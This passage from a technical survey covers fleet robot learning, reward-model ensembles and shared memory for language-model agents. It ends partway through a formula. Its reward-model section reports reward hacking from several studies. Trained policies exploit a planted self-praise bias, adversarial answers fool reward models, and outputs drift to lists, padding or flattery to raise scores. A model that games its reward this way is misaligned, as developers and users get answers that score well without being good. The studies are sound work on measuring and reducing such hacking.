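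RECAP scored lower on the long tasks even though it had about twice as much new robot data. But its policy changed only between two rounds of data collection, while the other policy kept changing as the robots worked. The other policy's higher scores may therefore come partly from faster feedback, not only from better value estimates.

### What a 30% success rate can mean

Suppose the shared store holds 100 runs in which a robot was about to lift the lid of a box, and 30 of them succeeded. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average outcome is 0.3, while the 0.9 quantile is 1 because only 70% of the outcomes are 0. The better value estimate of the two depends on why those 30 runs succeeded.

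The robots may have acted differently from one another. If gripping the lid by its edge always works and gripping it in the middle always fails, then the 30 robots that succeeded chose the edge. A policy that learns to do the same will succeed every time, so its value is 1, not the 0.3 averaged over the old mixture of grips.

The successes may also have been luck. If every robot used the same grip and the box happened to slip in 70 of 100 runs, the records contain no better grip to copy. The right value is then 0.3, and an upper quantile of the raw outcomes would be far too high.

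*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids this mistake by having the critic average over the outcomes of each action before the method makes an optimistic choice among the actions.

Wang and colleagues keep this order. Their formula uses the critic's values for the recorded actions rather than the raw outcomes, although they describe their model as learning the distribution of returns. If the successes were luck, an accurate critic gives every recorded grip a value of 0.3, so the 0.9 quantile is also 0.3. The quantile rises to 1 if the edge grip made the difference, because the critic then gives 30% of the recorded grips a value of 1.

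An inaccurate critic weakens this protection. Suppose the store holds many slightly different grips that all work 30% of the time. If each grip has ten trials and the critic learns each grip's measured success rate, the 0.9 quantile of those rates is 50%. Q-learning has the same upward bias when it takes a maximum over noisy estimates.

The third possibility is better hardware. Suppose the 30 successful runs came from robots with new rubber pads on their grippers, and the same grip fails with worn pads. The robots' environments then respond differently to the same action. A critic without information about the pads again learns a value of 0.3, which is wrong for every robot. The same value mismatch affected critics shared across game levels.

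The critic could also attribute success to the wrong cause. If the robots with new pads were running a version of the policy that gripped more softly, the records would show soft grips succeeding and firm ones failing, so the critic would value a soft grip at 1. After the whole fleet switched to soft grips, the robots with worn pads would still fail.

To separate these explanations, the critic needs repeated trials of similar actions and some information about the hardware, such as pad wear or the robot's identity. The critic in Learning While Deploying receives the robot's current observation and the instruction, so it can account for worn pads only if they affect that observation.

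*Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits the return of a run into the average return from the starting state, the effect of the agent's actions, and the effect of chance. Suppose the average return is 0.3 and a better grip raises the probability of success to 0.5. If the run then succeeds, with a return of 1, 0.2 of that return came from the action and 0.5 from chance. A difference in grippers that the state leaves out would also count as chance, but its effect would recur on the same robots, so grouping the chance term by robot could reveal a hardware problem.

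The policy may need the same information as the critic. If new and worn pads are equally common and each requires a different grip, a policy that can't distinguish them succeeds at most half the time. *TTSE* (2026) proves this limit for any hidden condition of this kind.

### How much the distribution helped

Wang and colleagues tested a version of their method that learns a single number for each state instead of a distribution.

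| Value model | Old records, grocery | Old records, long | With fleet, grocery | With fleet, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Distribution | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The single number was an expectile, an average that gives extra weight to the values above it. For 70 values of 0 and 30 values of 1, the 0.9 expectile is 0.79 and the plain average is 0.30, so this version was optimistic too.

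An advantage of the distribution is that the method can adjust its optimism to the state. Within fixed limits, it uses the quantile at level

base − 0.3 × spread

The spread is 0 if the critic is certain of one value and 1 if it considers all 201 possible values equally likely. The base is 0.9 while the fleet is running. If the critic gives the lid a 70% chance of having value 0 and a 30% chance of having value 1, the spread is about 0.12, so the level is 0.87 and the quantile is still 1. If the probability were spread evenly over half of the range, the level would drop to about 0.64.

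While the method trains on old records, the base is only 0.6. Since 70% of the values for the lid are 0, its quantile is also 0. A good action that makes up 30% of the records therefore has no effect on the target at this stage, even though Wang and colleagues chose a distribution partly to preserve rare successes.

On old records, the gain from learning a distribution seems to come from adjusting the level. The adjusted version scored 0.88 over all eight tasks. With the level fixed at 0.52, the adjusted version's average, the method scored 0.84, the same as the single-number version. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that, under ideal conditions, learning a distribution and then taking a fixed statistic from it gives the same answer as learning that statistic directly. They don't report this test with the fleet running, where the gain was largest.

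RECAP's value function also predicts a distribution over 201 possible returns, but Amin and colleagues use only its average.

### Copying successes without a value function

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, pooled runs from up to 96 robots without learning any values. In their approach, Collective Experience Learning, the policy imitates successful runs, and failed runs determine which parts it practices most:

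1. The robots carry out the task, and human operators label each run as a success or a failure.
2. For each failed run, a program takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end.
3. The program finds the ten most similar stretches in the stored successful runs, at most one from each, and adds a second before and after each stretch.
4. The policy trains on movements from the successful runs, with those in the matching stretches drawn more often.

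If one robot knocks over the lid while closing a box, the search should find other robots placing the lid correctly. After each search, every stored movement gets a new priority:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + the share of the movement inside a matching stretch

A movement enters the store with a priority of 0.5. Its priority rises to 1.44 if it lies entirely inside a matching stretch and falls to 0.44 if it lies outside, so the policy practices movements inside matching stretches about three times as often as those outside.

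Practicing the weakest part of a task can help more than practicing all parts equally. If a robot succeeds at one stage 50% of the time and at another 90% of the time, it completes both 45% of the time. Improving the first stage by ten percentage points raises this to 54%, while the same improvement to the second raises it to 50%. The search for the weakest part covers only the last few seconds before a failure, so it can miss an error the robot made a minute earlier.

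Imitating successes can improve a policy because better actions make up a larger share of the successes than of all attempts. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between a grip that works 90% of the time and one that works 30% of the time. The first grip accounts for three quarters of the successes. A policy that copies these successes uses that grip 75% of the time, and its success rate rises from 60% to 75%.

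Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of successful runs never makes a policy worse. If all the actions work equally well, only luck separates successful runs from failed ones, and imitation doesn't change the policy. In one of Russo's examples, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and imitation raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

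This guarantee depends on the definition of success. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) addresses policies that aim for high returns in environments with chance events. Such policies can learn to copy risky actions that succeeded by luck. Collective Experience Learning reduces this risk by keeping every successful run instead of only the fastest or highest-scoring ones.

### Results with up to 96 robots

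Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, starting from human demonstrations and corrections. They tested the policies on two robots that had collected no training data, with 60 trials on each robot. The table gives success rates for the largest fleet used on each task.

| Task | Robots | Starting policy | RECAP | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
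| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

Packaging a phone takes two to three minutes and includes placing five items in a box and closing it. Six people controlling the robots remotely succeeded in 75% of their attempts.

These results do not show that learning values is unhelpful. RECAP had human corrections, but it went through only one round of improvement, which the original method can repeat. For phone packaging, it also had only 1,436 runs, while the 96 robots collected 9,834. At the same pace, 16 robots would have collected about 1,600. With a fleet of that size, Collective Experience Learning reached 86.7%, which put it about 12 points ahead of RECAP instead of 23.

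The two fleet methods have not been compared directly. Their experiments used different robot models, tasks and scoring, and only Learning While Deploying trained one policy for all its tasks.

Success at phone packaging rose steadily with the size of the fleet:

| Robots | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the variety of robots from the effect of the number of runs. The last increase in fleet size, from 64 robots to 96, came with only four more successes in 120 trials.

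Training with four or eight robots made the phone-packaging policy worse. The smallest fleet's policy ended up worse than the starting policy in all five tasks, though by only two or three trials in the flower and clothes tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may have too few kinds of successful runs to match their failures.

The search for matching stretches was also essential. When 16 robots learned phone packaging without it and practiced all successful movements equally, they fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. This doesn't contradict Russo's proof, because the proof assumes that the policy reproduces the distribution of successful actions exactly. The proof also requires the state to include the robot's history if the runs come from a mixture of policies, as they do when robots run different versions of the policy.

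Operators still labeled every run, reset the scene and watched for safety problems, though they gave no further demonstrations or corrections. With 96 robots, the fleet finished about 24 runs per minute, so the operators together had to label a run about every two and a half seconds.

### Keeping a fleet running

A central learner improves the policy while robots are working with older versions. In Learning While Deploying, a finished run typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. Robots switched policies only between runs, so a robot could spend several minutes on an outdated one. A critic can still learn the value of an outdated movement, but a policy trained by imitation copies it, so Collective Experience Learning keeps only the more recent successes.

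Updating the robots more often does not always improve their performance. In tests with 16 robots packaging phones, sending out a new policy every 500 training steps led to a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 80.0% for every 1,500 steps and 75.0% for every 100. Yu and colleagues think very frequent updates may leave too little experience from each version of the policy.

The robots also contributed unequally. In the 96-robot experiment, each completed between 45 and 222 runs. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of theirs, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most. The robots shared a policy, apart from delays in updating it, so differences in hardware or workstations may partly explain the gap, as with the worn gripper pads. Only successful runs supply movements to imitate, so the policy learns mostly from the robots that already do well. The other robots mainly influence which of those movements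 it practices.

Waiting for every robot to finish one run before each policy update would even out the robots' contributions but waste most of the fleet's time. When Yu and colleagues replayed the recorded timings under this rule, they found that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many runs.

Faults interrupted at least one robot every 22 minutes on average. Because each robot could restart without stopping the others, the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults. If every fault had stopped all the robots for five minutes, the fleet would have completed 14% fewer runs.

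A restart can also corrupt the shared data. If a robot's control program crashes, an action computed for its last observation may arrive after a new program has started. The robot would then act on outdated information, and the record would pair that action with the wrong observation. Neither mistake causes an error message, so the policy could keep learning from false records. To prevent this, the system tags each request with the sending program's identity, and a restarted program discards replies meant for the old one.

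## Combining reward models that share errors

The people running a robot fleet can see whether a box has been closed. It is harder to check whether a written answer is helpful, so developers of language models often use a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the answer that a person preferred. If the network gives the two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability

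1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.

A reward model's score resembles a value estimate for a state where the answer is finished. No later rewards follow, so the score requires no discounting or bootstrapping, and an error in one score doesn't spread backwards to others the way it does in a Q-table. But a language model trained on the scores learns to write answers that score highly, including some that don't deserve to.

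### How the score can rise while quality falls

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, and training changes its weights to raise the average score. A penalty usually limits how far the policy drifts from its starting version.

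Both methods can optimize too far, but measuring this with human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized against a small model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a particular flaw.

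*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately added a bias toward self-praise to the scores used in training. The resulting policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without the bias. In two of the eight settings, the policy never learned to exploit the planted bias, possibly because it rarely produced the favored behavior by chance.

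Reward models have many flaws that nobody introduced deliberately. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available models on pairs containing a good answer and an answer designed to exploit reward models. The models' average rates of scoring the good answer higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. On hedge stripping, one type of attack, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs.

### Ways to pool the scores

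If different reward models have different flaws, pooling their scores should make any one flaw harder to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three pooling rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the scores' variance. The table applies these rules to three answers, each scored by five models.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
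|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor, fools one model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Poor, fools all five | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Between the first two answers, the mean picks the poor one and both cautious rules pick the good one. All three rules rank the last answer highest.

For search programs whose cost estimates never exceed the true cost, taking the maximum was the best rule. With reward models the danger is overrating an answer, so the minimum is the cautious choice, because it overrates an answer only if every model does.

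Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which ordinary training does not provide. Adding 10 to all of one model's scores for a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged, because only differences between scores matter. But the minimum would then almost never come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair roughly zero.

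Developers can also average the models' weights instead of their scores, if the weights are compatible.

### The limit on what averaging removes

How much the mean helps depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Suppose each of n models makes errors that average zero and have variance s², and the correlation between any two models' errors is r. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Averaging divides the sum by n, and therefore its variance by n²:

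[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

If n = 5 reward models each have error variance s = 1, and the errors of every pair have correlation r = 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. Adding more models with the same variance and correlation shrinks only the second term, so the variance can never fall below 0.5.

| Number of models | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.5 |
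|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones. A hundred are worth just under two.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that a panel of four reward models from three model families was worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of a little over 0.5. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Kohli in which nine leading language models from seven families, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

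### What a search for the highest score finds

The variance describes the error on a typical answer, but picking the highest score favors overrated answers, as the maximum does in Q-learning. Suppose a language model writes K equally good answers, and the scoring errors are normally distributed and independent across answers. The table shows how much the highest-scoring answer is overrated on average, again with s = 1.

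| Answers searched | One model | Five models, r = 0.5 | Unlimited models, r = 0.5 | Five models, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.94 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 1.72 |

Pooling five correlated models reduces the overrating by 23%, but searching 10,000 answers instead of 100 more than cancels the gain.

Pooling also increases the shared error in the selected answer, even though it reduces the total error. With r = 0.5, each model's error can be split into a part that all the models share and a part of its own, each with a variance of 0.5. When one model scores 100 answers, the top-scoring answer is overrated by 2.51, of which half, or 1.25, is shared error. Averaging five models cuts the variance of the separate parts to 0.1 but leaves that of the shared part at 0.5. The top-scoring answer is then overrated by 1.94, of which five-sixths,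 or 1.62, is shared error.

The total overrating falls, but the shared part rises because, with the models' separate errors mostly averaged out, the search selects more strongly for answers that every model overrates. Adding a sixth model of the same kind as a check would not help much, because it would also overrate the winner by 1.62 on average.

Afrin and Shihab prove a more general limit that allows the answers to differ in quality. If the pooled error has variance v, its average on the selected answer is at most

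√(2v × ln K)

With v = 0.6 and K = 100, this gives a bound of 2.35, compared with 1.94 in the example. On average, the selected answer is worse than the best of the K answers by at most twice the bound. The proof assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve of variance v. It leaves out any error that affects all answers to a prompt equally, since such an error inflates the scores but doesn't change which answer is selected.

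The limit fits best-of-n sampling better than reinforcement learning, because training can lead the policy to write answers unlike any in the preference data, and the reward models' errors on those answers may be larger and more alike. Afrin and Shihab extend the proof to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits after every step.

### Five models with different seeds

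The most informative early experiments on shared errors came from Eisenstein and colleagues at Google in 2023. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each model into a reward model five times, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

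This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members came from different pretraining runs. In the other, they shared a pretrained model and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the later training on the task's labels. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding false statements.

The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but often preferred different summaries. On Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models agreed with the human label 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they didn't.

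Shared pretraining also made the models overrate the same summaries. A summary picked at random scored 0.67 on average. When one model picked the best of 64, that summary scored 2.88 on the same model, 2.63 on models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 on models with different pretraining. The gain over a random summary was therefore 89% as large on models with the same pretraining as on the model that picked it, and 76% as large on models with different pretraining.

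The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy, as scored by a larger reward model. It covers only the largest models and ensembles that used the mean.

| Task | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pooling rule mattered less than the choice of members. On Reddit summaries, the ensemble whose members had different pretraining won 90.0% of the time with the mean, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. A median can filter out a deliberately false report from one member, but not an error that most members make.

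The limits were clearer in reinforcement learning, where even the better ensemble only reduced the decline in quality. With the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues cut the penalty for drifting from the starting policy to a tenth. On Reddit summaries, the larger model's score for the resulting policy fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

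They identified five habits that survived even in ensembles with different pretraining:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About half had this format after training, compared with 8% of the replies in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers, which made them less specific.

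In each case, all five reward models gave higher scores to outputs that showed the habit. Some of these preferences had a basis in the data. For example, people slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries. Training then made the summaries much longer than any in the data, and all the models extrapolated the preference for length in the same way.

Coste and colleagues had reported better results earlier the same year. Their five reward models were built on the same pretrained model, and a larger gold model provided the labels. In some tests, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimization with either cautious rule, but averaging the rewards led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed only a small penalty on drift to prevent overoptimization.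 A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably hurt performance.

The difference may come partly from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two tasks, and people may judge answers by features that none of the models learned. A gold model is a neural network too, and if it also overrates lists, an experiment that treats its scores as the truth can't detect that error. Eisenstein and colleagues found a sign of this when a separate language model that was not trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

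### Converging on the wrong reward

Adding members to an ensemble makes its result more predictable, but not necessarily better. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove this for reward models drawn independently from the same distribution, such as repeated runs of one training procedure. As the number of models, n, grows, the true reward of a policy trained on their mean approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward model. The expected gap shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves it.

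Adding more reward models brings the policy closer to one that optimizes the average reward model. If that average is correct, the policy becomes as good as one trained on the true reward, but adding models does not remove a bias they share. Statistically independent training runs can still share errors because the same procedure produced all of them.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that training finds the best policy under the penalty on drift. That policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

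Suppose a policy is initially equally likely to give an honest answer, whose true reward is 1, or a flattering answer, whose true reward is 0. The average reward model correctly scores the honest answer at 1 but scores the flattering answer at 2.

| Policy | True reward with λ = 1 | True reward with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained on the true reward | 0.73 | 0.99 |
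| Trained on a very large ensemble | 0.27 | 0.007 |

Lowering the penalty weight λ helps when the reward is right but does more harm when it is wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show in general that the effect of a scoring error grows exponentially as λ falls.

The theorem is of little use for deciding how many models are enough, because its bound contains a constant that can be as large as e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible score. With M = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, but their result is consistent with the practices that remained in use in the 2023 ensembles.

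Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit of real ensembles on school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and up to five reward models chose among them. On the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct 37% of the time, but choosing the answer with the highest mean score from all five reward models gave a correct one only 10% of the time.

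Together, the five models still selected a correct answer on more problems than a single model did on average, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the five other rules tested, including the minimum and weights based on the measured correlations, was clearly better than the plain mean at selecting correct answers. Since the small model got only 3% of its answers right, the test may have been too hard to reveal differences between the rules.

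### Merging reward models into one

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024, *WARM*) averaged the reward models' weights to avoid running a whole ensemble. All their reward models came from one pretrained model and were trained on the same preference data, but they differed in data order, learning rate and other settings, and some started from different checkpoints.

On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with the merged reward model beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to a larger language model. Reward hacking still occurred, but later. Merging ten models instead of six delayed it further but did not improve the best result, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

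Averaging weights can suppress an error that only one model makes more than averaging scores does. Suppose one of five models learns to reward exclamation marks, through a hidden unit with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1. In the other four, both weights are 0. Averaging the scores leaves 0.2 of the effect. Averaging the weights makes each weight 0.2, so only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the effect remains.

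Ramé and colleagues show, for a simplified two-layer network, that if a share p of training runs learns a feature, averaging the runs' scores, as an ensemble does, scales the feature's contribution by p, while averaging their weights scales it by p². To test this, they swapped a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

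But if every run learns to reward long answers, then p = 1, and the feature keeps its full weight either way. Averaging weights removes errors specific to individual runs, but not errors that all runs share.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) merge parts of a single reward model. They make eight copies, called experts, of certain layers. One expert is always active and supplies 75% of the output, while a router selects among the other seven. After training the model on preferences, they average all eight experts into one ordinary network.

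With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the versions that activated four or six of the seven routed experts generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models or a weight average of three. The gold scores still fell somewhat after their peak. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed some errors that they shared.

Merging can also add knowledge that the preference data lacks. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged a general reward model with a language model trained for mathematics, giving the mathematics model a weight of 35%. The reward model's accuracy on mathematical comparisons rose from 68.2% to 85.2%. When it chose among 16 answers to school mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. Its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 47.6% to 44.7%.

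Additional reward models trained on the same general preferences would probably have shared the original's weakness in mathematics. Lin and colleagues did not use the merged model in reinforcement learning, though, so it is unclear whether a policy trained against the model would learn to exploit it. They also note that merging does not remove the original model's biases.

### Measuring and increasing independence

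It is tempting to use disagreement between the models as a measure of risk, but disagreement shows only the errors that they don't share. Suppose two ensembles of five models each have a total error variance of 1 per model:

| Shared part | Separate part | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The models in the second ensemble disagree nine times as much, yet their mean is far more accurate.

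A developer cannot use the scores alone to detect an error that all the models share. If five models all give a list-style answer a score of 7, its true quality may be 7, or it may be 5 with every model overrating lists by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as human ratings or a program that checks the answer.

When a single stronger model is used as the reference, its own errors can look like errors that all the tested models share. If the errors of the tested models and the reference are all independent with variance 1, each model's error measured against the reference has variance 2, and any two of these measured errors have covariance 1. Their measured correlation is therefore 0.5, although the true correlation is zero.

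Afrin and Shihab avoid this by using two references. They measure one model's error against the first reference and another model's error against the second, then average the product of the two over many answers. If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the tested models' errors, the references' errors average out, leaving the true covariance between the models' errors. In simulations, this method recovered the covariance almost exactly.

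This is harder with real references. Two reward models from different families, used as references, had a rank correlation with each other of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of them must therefore be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answer. Even on mathematics, the 80 available pairs of answers were too few for a useful guarantee, which Afrin and Shihab estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

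Developers can make errors more independent by varying what the models learn from. Separate pretraining runs helped in 2023, but they are expensive. Training each reward model on different preference data is cheaper, but each model trains on fewer examples and makes larger errors. Suppose splitting the data lowers the correlation among five models from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises each model's error variance from 1 to 1.3. The variance of the mean falls slightly, from 0.6 to 1.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/5) = 0.57. If each model's error variance rose to 1.4, the variance of the mean would rise to 0.62.

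Choosing models from different companies may help less than expected. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated, even across developers and designs.

A policy trained hard enough can find the errors that remain after pooling. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with several models evaluating its solutions. The pooled reward was smoother than the reward from one evaluator. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the pooled reward kept rising. The researchers could measure this decline because the problems had known answers.

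## Language-model agents with a common memory

Developers use reward models to change a language model's weights. A language-model agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed, by storing text about past tasks and reading it before new ones. Agents that read and write the same store have a common memory, so each can use what the others learned.

### A lesson as a heuristic

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) describes three kinds of entry that a memory can hold. A stored run records what an agent observed and did. A reflection criticizes or corrects one run. A rule states what several similar runs have in common. When a new task arrives, the system adds the entries that seem most relevant to the model's prompt.

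For example, suppose several coding agents repair failed software builds. Reading the error log takes 20 minutes and always leads to a fix. Clearing the cache takes 10 minutes and fixes a share p of failures. An agent that clears the cache first, and reads the log only if that fails, needs on average

10 + (1 − p) × 20 minutes

Clearing the cache first therefore saves time only if p is above one half. Instead of 20 minutes, it takes an average of 14 in a project where p is 0.8 and 28 in one where p is 0.1.

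An agent in the first project might write, "When a build fails, clear the cache first." Like a heuristic function, this lesson ranks the actions without any search. A value table would list −14 and −20 for the two actions, perhaps with the number of trials behind each. The written lesson omits how much better clearing the cache is, how many runs support it, and that it applies only to the first project. An agent that follows it in the second project loses eight minutes per failure.

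A lesson stored as text without a numerical value is harder to correct. After a bad result, a Q-learning agent lowers its estimate a little, while a language-model agent has to keep, rewrite or delete the sentence that states the lesson.

Lessons can also go out of date. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign because it still looks relevant. If the first project's developers repair their cache, the lesson will still match every failed build, so the system will keep retrieving it.

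A larger memory makes retrieval harder. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes how redundant, outdated and conflicting entries build up as a store grows. A good lesson can drop so far down the search results that agents no longer see it.

### Sharing rules across environments

Several systems already pool runs from different agents. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu et al., 2026) describes one of them, Agent KB (Tang et al., 2025), as collecting runs from agents built with different software frameworks and organizing them into a knowledge base for planning and feedback in other domains.

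Liao and colleagues designed their own system, MemCo, for agents that work in different environments. Each agent has a local memory, and all of them share a global one:

1. After each run, the agent adds its observations, actions and results to its local memory, and extracts rules from them.
2. The system rewrites each rule in general terms. The location of a particular kettle stays local, but "fill the container, then heat it" can be shared.
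3. It combines rules from different agents if their conditions, actions and results match exactly, and adds up the runs that support or contradict them.
4. It moves a rule to the global memory if the evidence is strong enough.
5. Before each action, an agent retrieves up to five local and five global entries, leaving out those that conflict with its current situation.

This restores two of the things missing from the cache lesson, a count and a scope. Each run casts at most one vote on a rule. With n⁺ supporting votes, n⁻ contradicting votes and n votes in total, the rule's score is

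[n⁺ + z²/2 − z × √(n⁺n⁻/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

where z is 1.645. This is the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of how often the rule holds. The system shares rules that score at least 0.35.

| Supporting runs | Contradicting runs | Score | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 0.27 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 43 | 57 | 0.35 | Yes |

The threshold mainly keeps out rules with little evidence. A rule can pass with two successful runs, even from the same agent, or with many runs that contradict it more often than they support it. The votes measure whether the expected result followed, but not whether another action would have been faster.

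Giving each run one vote does not make the votes independent. Once the system shares a rule, other agents may follow it and produce more runs that support it. This is a form of the double counting that can affect shared value tables.

Liao and colleagues tested MemCo on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean cloth on a counter. Four agents collected the experience. The table gives success rates in room layouts that none of these agents had seen. G-Memory is an earlier shared memory.

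| Model | No stored memory | G-Memory | MemCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 53.8% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7% | 87.2% | 97.5% |

The benefit of MemCo depended heavily on the model. It had the highest accuracy in 10 of 12 settings across a fact-checking benchmark, a set of planning problems and ALFWorld. On the planning problems, however, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with MemCo (55.6%) than with no stored memory (57.8%).

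Further tests with Qwen3-32B all used one saved copy of the local memories. In new layouts, agents succeeded 89.6% of the time with only their local memories, 97.1% with only the global memory and 97.9% with both. Sharing rules therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement over local memory.

Choosing rules that suited the current situation mattered far more than keeping weakly supported ones out of the global memory. Replacing the Wilson bound with the plain support rate increased that memory from 426 rules to 736 and lowered success in new layouts by only 1.4 percentage points. Success fell by 16.1 points when the system instead gave agents a fixed set of five local and five global entries.

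### How a deleted rule comes back

Suppose an agent in the second project reads the cache lesson and clears the cache. The build still fails, so the agent reads the log and fixes the build. The memory records the run as a success. When a model later extracts a rule from this run, it may write, "Clear the cache, then read the log." Deleting the original lesson then leaves both the new rule and the run that produced it in memory.

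Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call it error reproduction when a faulty rule shapes an agent's run and that run produces a new rule with the same error.

They break the probability of this into three factors:

q × α × η

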